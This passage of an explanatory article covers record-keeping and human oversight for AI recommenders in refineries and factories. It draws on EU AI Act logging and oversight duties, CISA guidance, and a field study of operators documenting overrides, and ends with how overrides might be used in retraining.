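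In the crude-unit case, the engineers raise the cap from 24,000 to 24,600 until the next maintenance shutdown. The crew then opens exchanger 3, finds the deposits and cleans it. The engineers restore the clean value in the plant model, confirm it with the thermometers, and remove the cap. The outcome field can now read: "Fouled. Warmed the crude by 18 °C instead of 30. Unit could run at 24,600."

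### European law and the CISA guidance

The EU AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes these as systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same list, which doesn't include refineries or chemical works. Their AI could still fall under a different high-risk category if it is part of a product covered by safety law, such as machinery.

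Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property. A recommender that only looks for a cheaper way to run a power station would probably not qualify, but one that decides when to disconnect customers to save the grid might. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. That description is based on draft guidelines, which may still change.

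The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI built into products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which matters in plants that keep control software for many years.

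Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

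These articles don't require a record of why the operator overrode a recommendation, so a company could comply without documenting the suspected fouling. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Refineries often run for several years between major shutdowns, so a plant that kept its logs only for the minimum time might delete the recommendation before anyone opened the exchanger.

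The CISA guidance of 3 December 2025 is not legally binding. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. For AI that only advises, CISA suggests putting the recommendations through an existing change management process. This would suit CISA's example, a system that recommends when to service equipment, but it would be unworkable for a real-time optimiser that produces new setpoints every few hours, unless the plant approved a range of setpoints in advance and reviewed only those outside it.

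CISA is more cautious about AI that changes the controls itself, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Plants should ask vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. The agencies' combined experience gives this guidance some weight, but the guidance does not report trials of the measures.

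### Objections from the factory floor

Operators may have no time to write records, or may fear what managers will do with them. The most relevant evidence comes from Kernan Freire and colleagues, who tried four versions of an assistant for recording and sharing knowledge over two years at two detergent factories in two European countries. Each production line normally had two operators per shift and could switch between more than a hundred products. The researchers analysed 251 comments from about 40 operators, managers and technicians. These comments are opinions and observations, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Detergent lines also carry different risks from refineries.

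The factories already had an issue-reporting system, but operators often didn't use it because they considered it unreliable. Managers had bought tablets for documentation seven years earlier, and nobody had adopted them. The managers wanted detailed entries, while the operators wanted to write as little as possible. One operator thought an error code and a description would be enough.

If an operator overrides a recommender six times in a shift and each record takes five minutes, the paperwork takes half an hour. Software could reduce that time by filling in most of the fields. Kernan Freire and colleagues used live machine data to offer likely error codes and components as buttons, and found that this made the assistant easier to use. Voice entry worked badly because of noise and factory jargon. A plant could also ask for a full record only when an override will outlast the shift or affects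 a safety limit.

Writing entries takes effort, but it may save time. One participant estimated that each line lost about half an hour a day on problems that someone had already solved. But the person who writes an entry is often not the one who benefits from it, and the researchers saw the strongest motivation among experts who already trained new staff.

Fear of surveillance is harder to deal with. One version of the assistant used cameras to work out which machine an operator was standing beside. The software reduced each person to an anonymous skeleton of 18 points, and factory staff could not see the data. The workers' council and all the operators the researchers spoke to had approved the tracking, but someone still put a sticker over a camera. Managers pressed the researchers to repair the system, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and turned the tracking off. Another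 operator, by contrast, wanted enough cameras to cover the whole line.

Bad records also protected operators, who could reply that the data were inaccurate when managers asked why production had been low on a shift. An accurate override log would remove that defence, so operators have a reason to keep its entries vague if managers use the log to judge them. Most operators in the study accepted the collection of sensitive data if the researchers restricted access to it, particularly managers' access.

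Anonymity helps less in a refinery, because an engineer may need to ask the operator what she meant. The plant could show her name only to the people investigating the override and agree with the workforce not to use the records to assess performance. Kernan Freire and colleagues also regretted that the workers' councils took part only at the start of the project, when many details were still unclear. Operators may still not trust the arrangement.

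Operators may also fill in the records carelessly. If the screen offers a list of reason codes, busy operators can pick the first one, such as "process conditions", and the log will fill up with it. At one of the factories, operators were supposed to turn over a card after each small maintenance task, but one operator said that people frequently turned the cards without doing the task.

A required sentence of evidence is harder to fake than a code, and an engineer can check a few entries each week against the plant's data. If hardly anyone acts on the entries, operators will reasonably conclude the form is pointless. In the last version of the factory assistant, a language model checked whether a report was logical and agreed with earlier entries, and a person with authority then approved it. Managers liked the automatic check, but the study did not measure whether it made the reports more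 accurate, and a careless but plausible entry could pass. The statistical test for expert information can show whether a set of overrides contains anything beyond the recorded data, but it cannot validate a single entry.

If engineers retrain a model on every override as if it were correct, the model will copy operators' mistaken beliefs along with their useful knowledge. Having senior operators approve overrides does not remove this risk when they share the mistaken belief, as the crews at Texas City did. A correct override can also become outdated when the plant changes. An operator at the detergent factories pointed out that modifications sometimes let a machine run faster, so an old speed limit would slow it unnecessarily. Kernan Freire and colleagues recommend continually checking entries for conflicts and outdated advice.

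It is safer to retrain only on overrides whose outcomes have been independently checked, and to mark the rest as unresolved. For exchanger 3, the useful training data are the measured rise of 18 °C and the step test results. The model should not recommend against 25,000 barrels after the crew has cleaned the exchanger just because an operator refused that rate one night.
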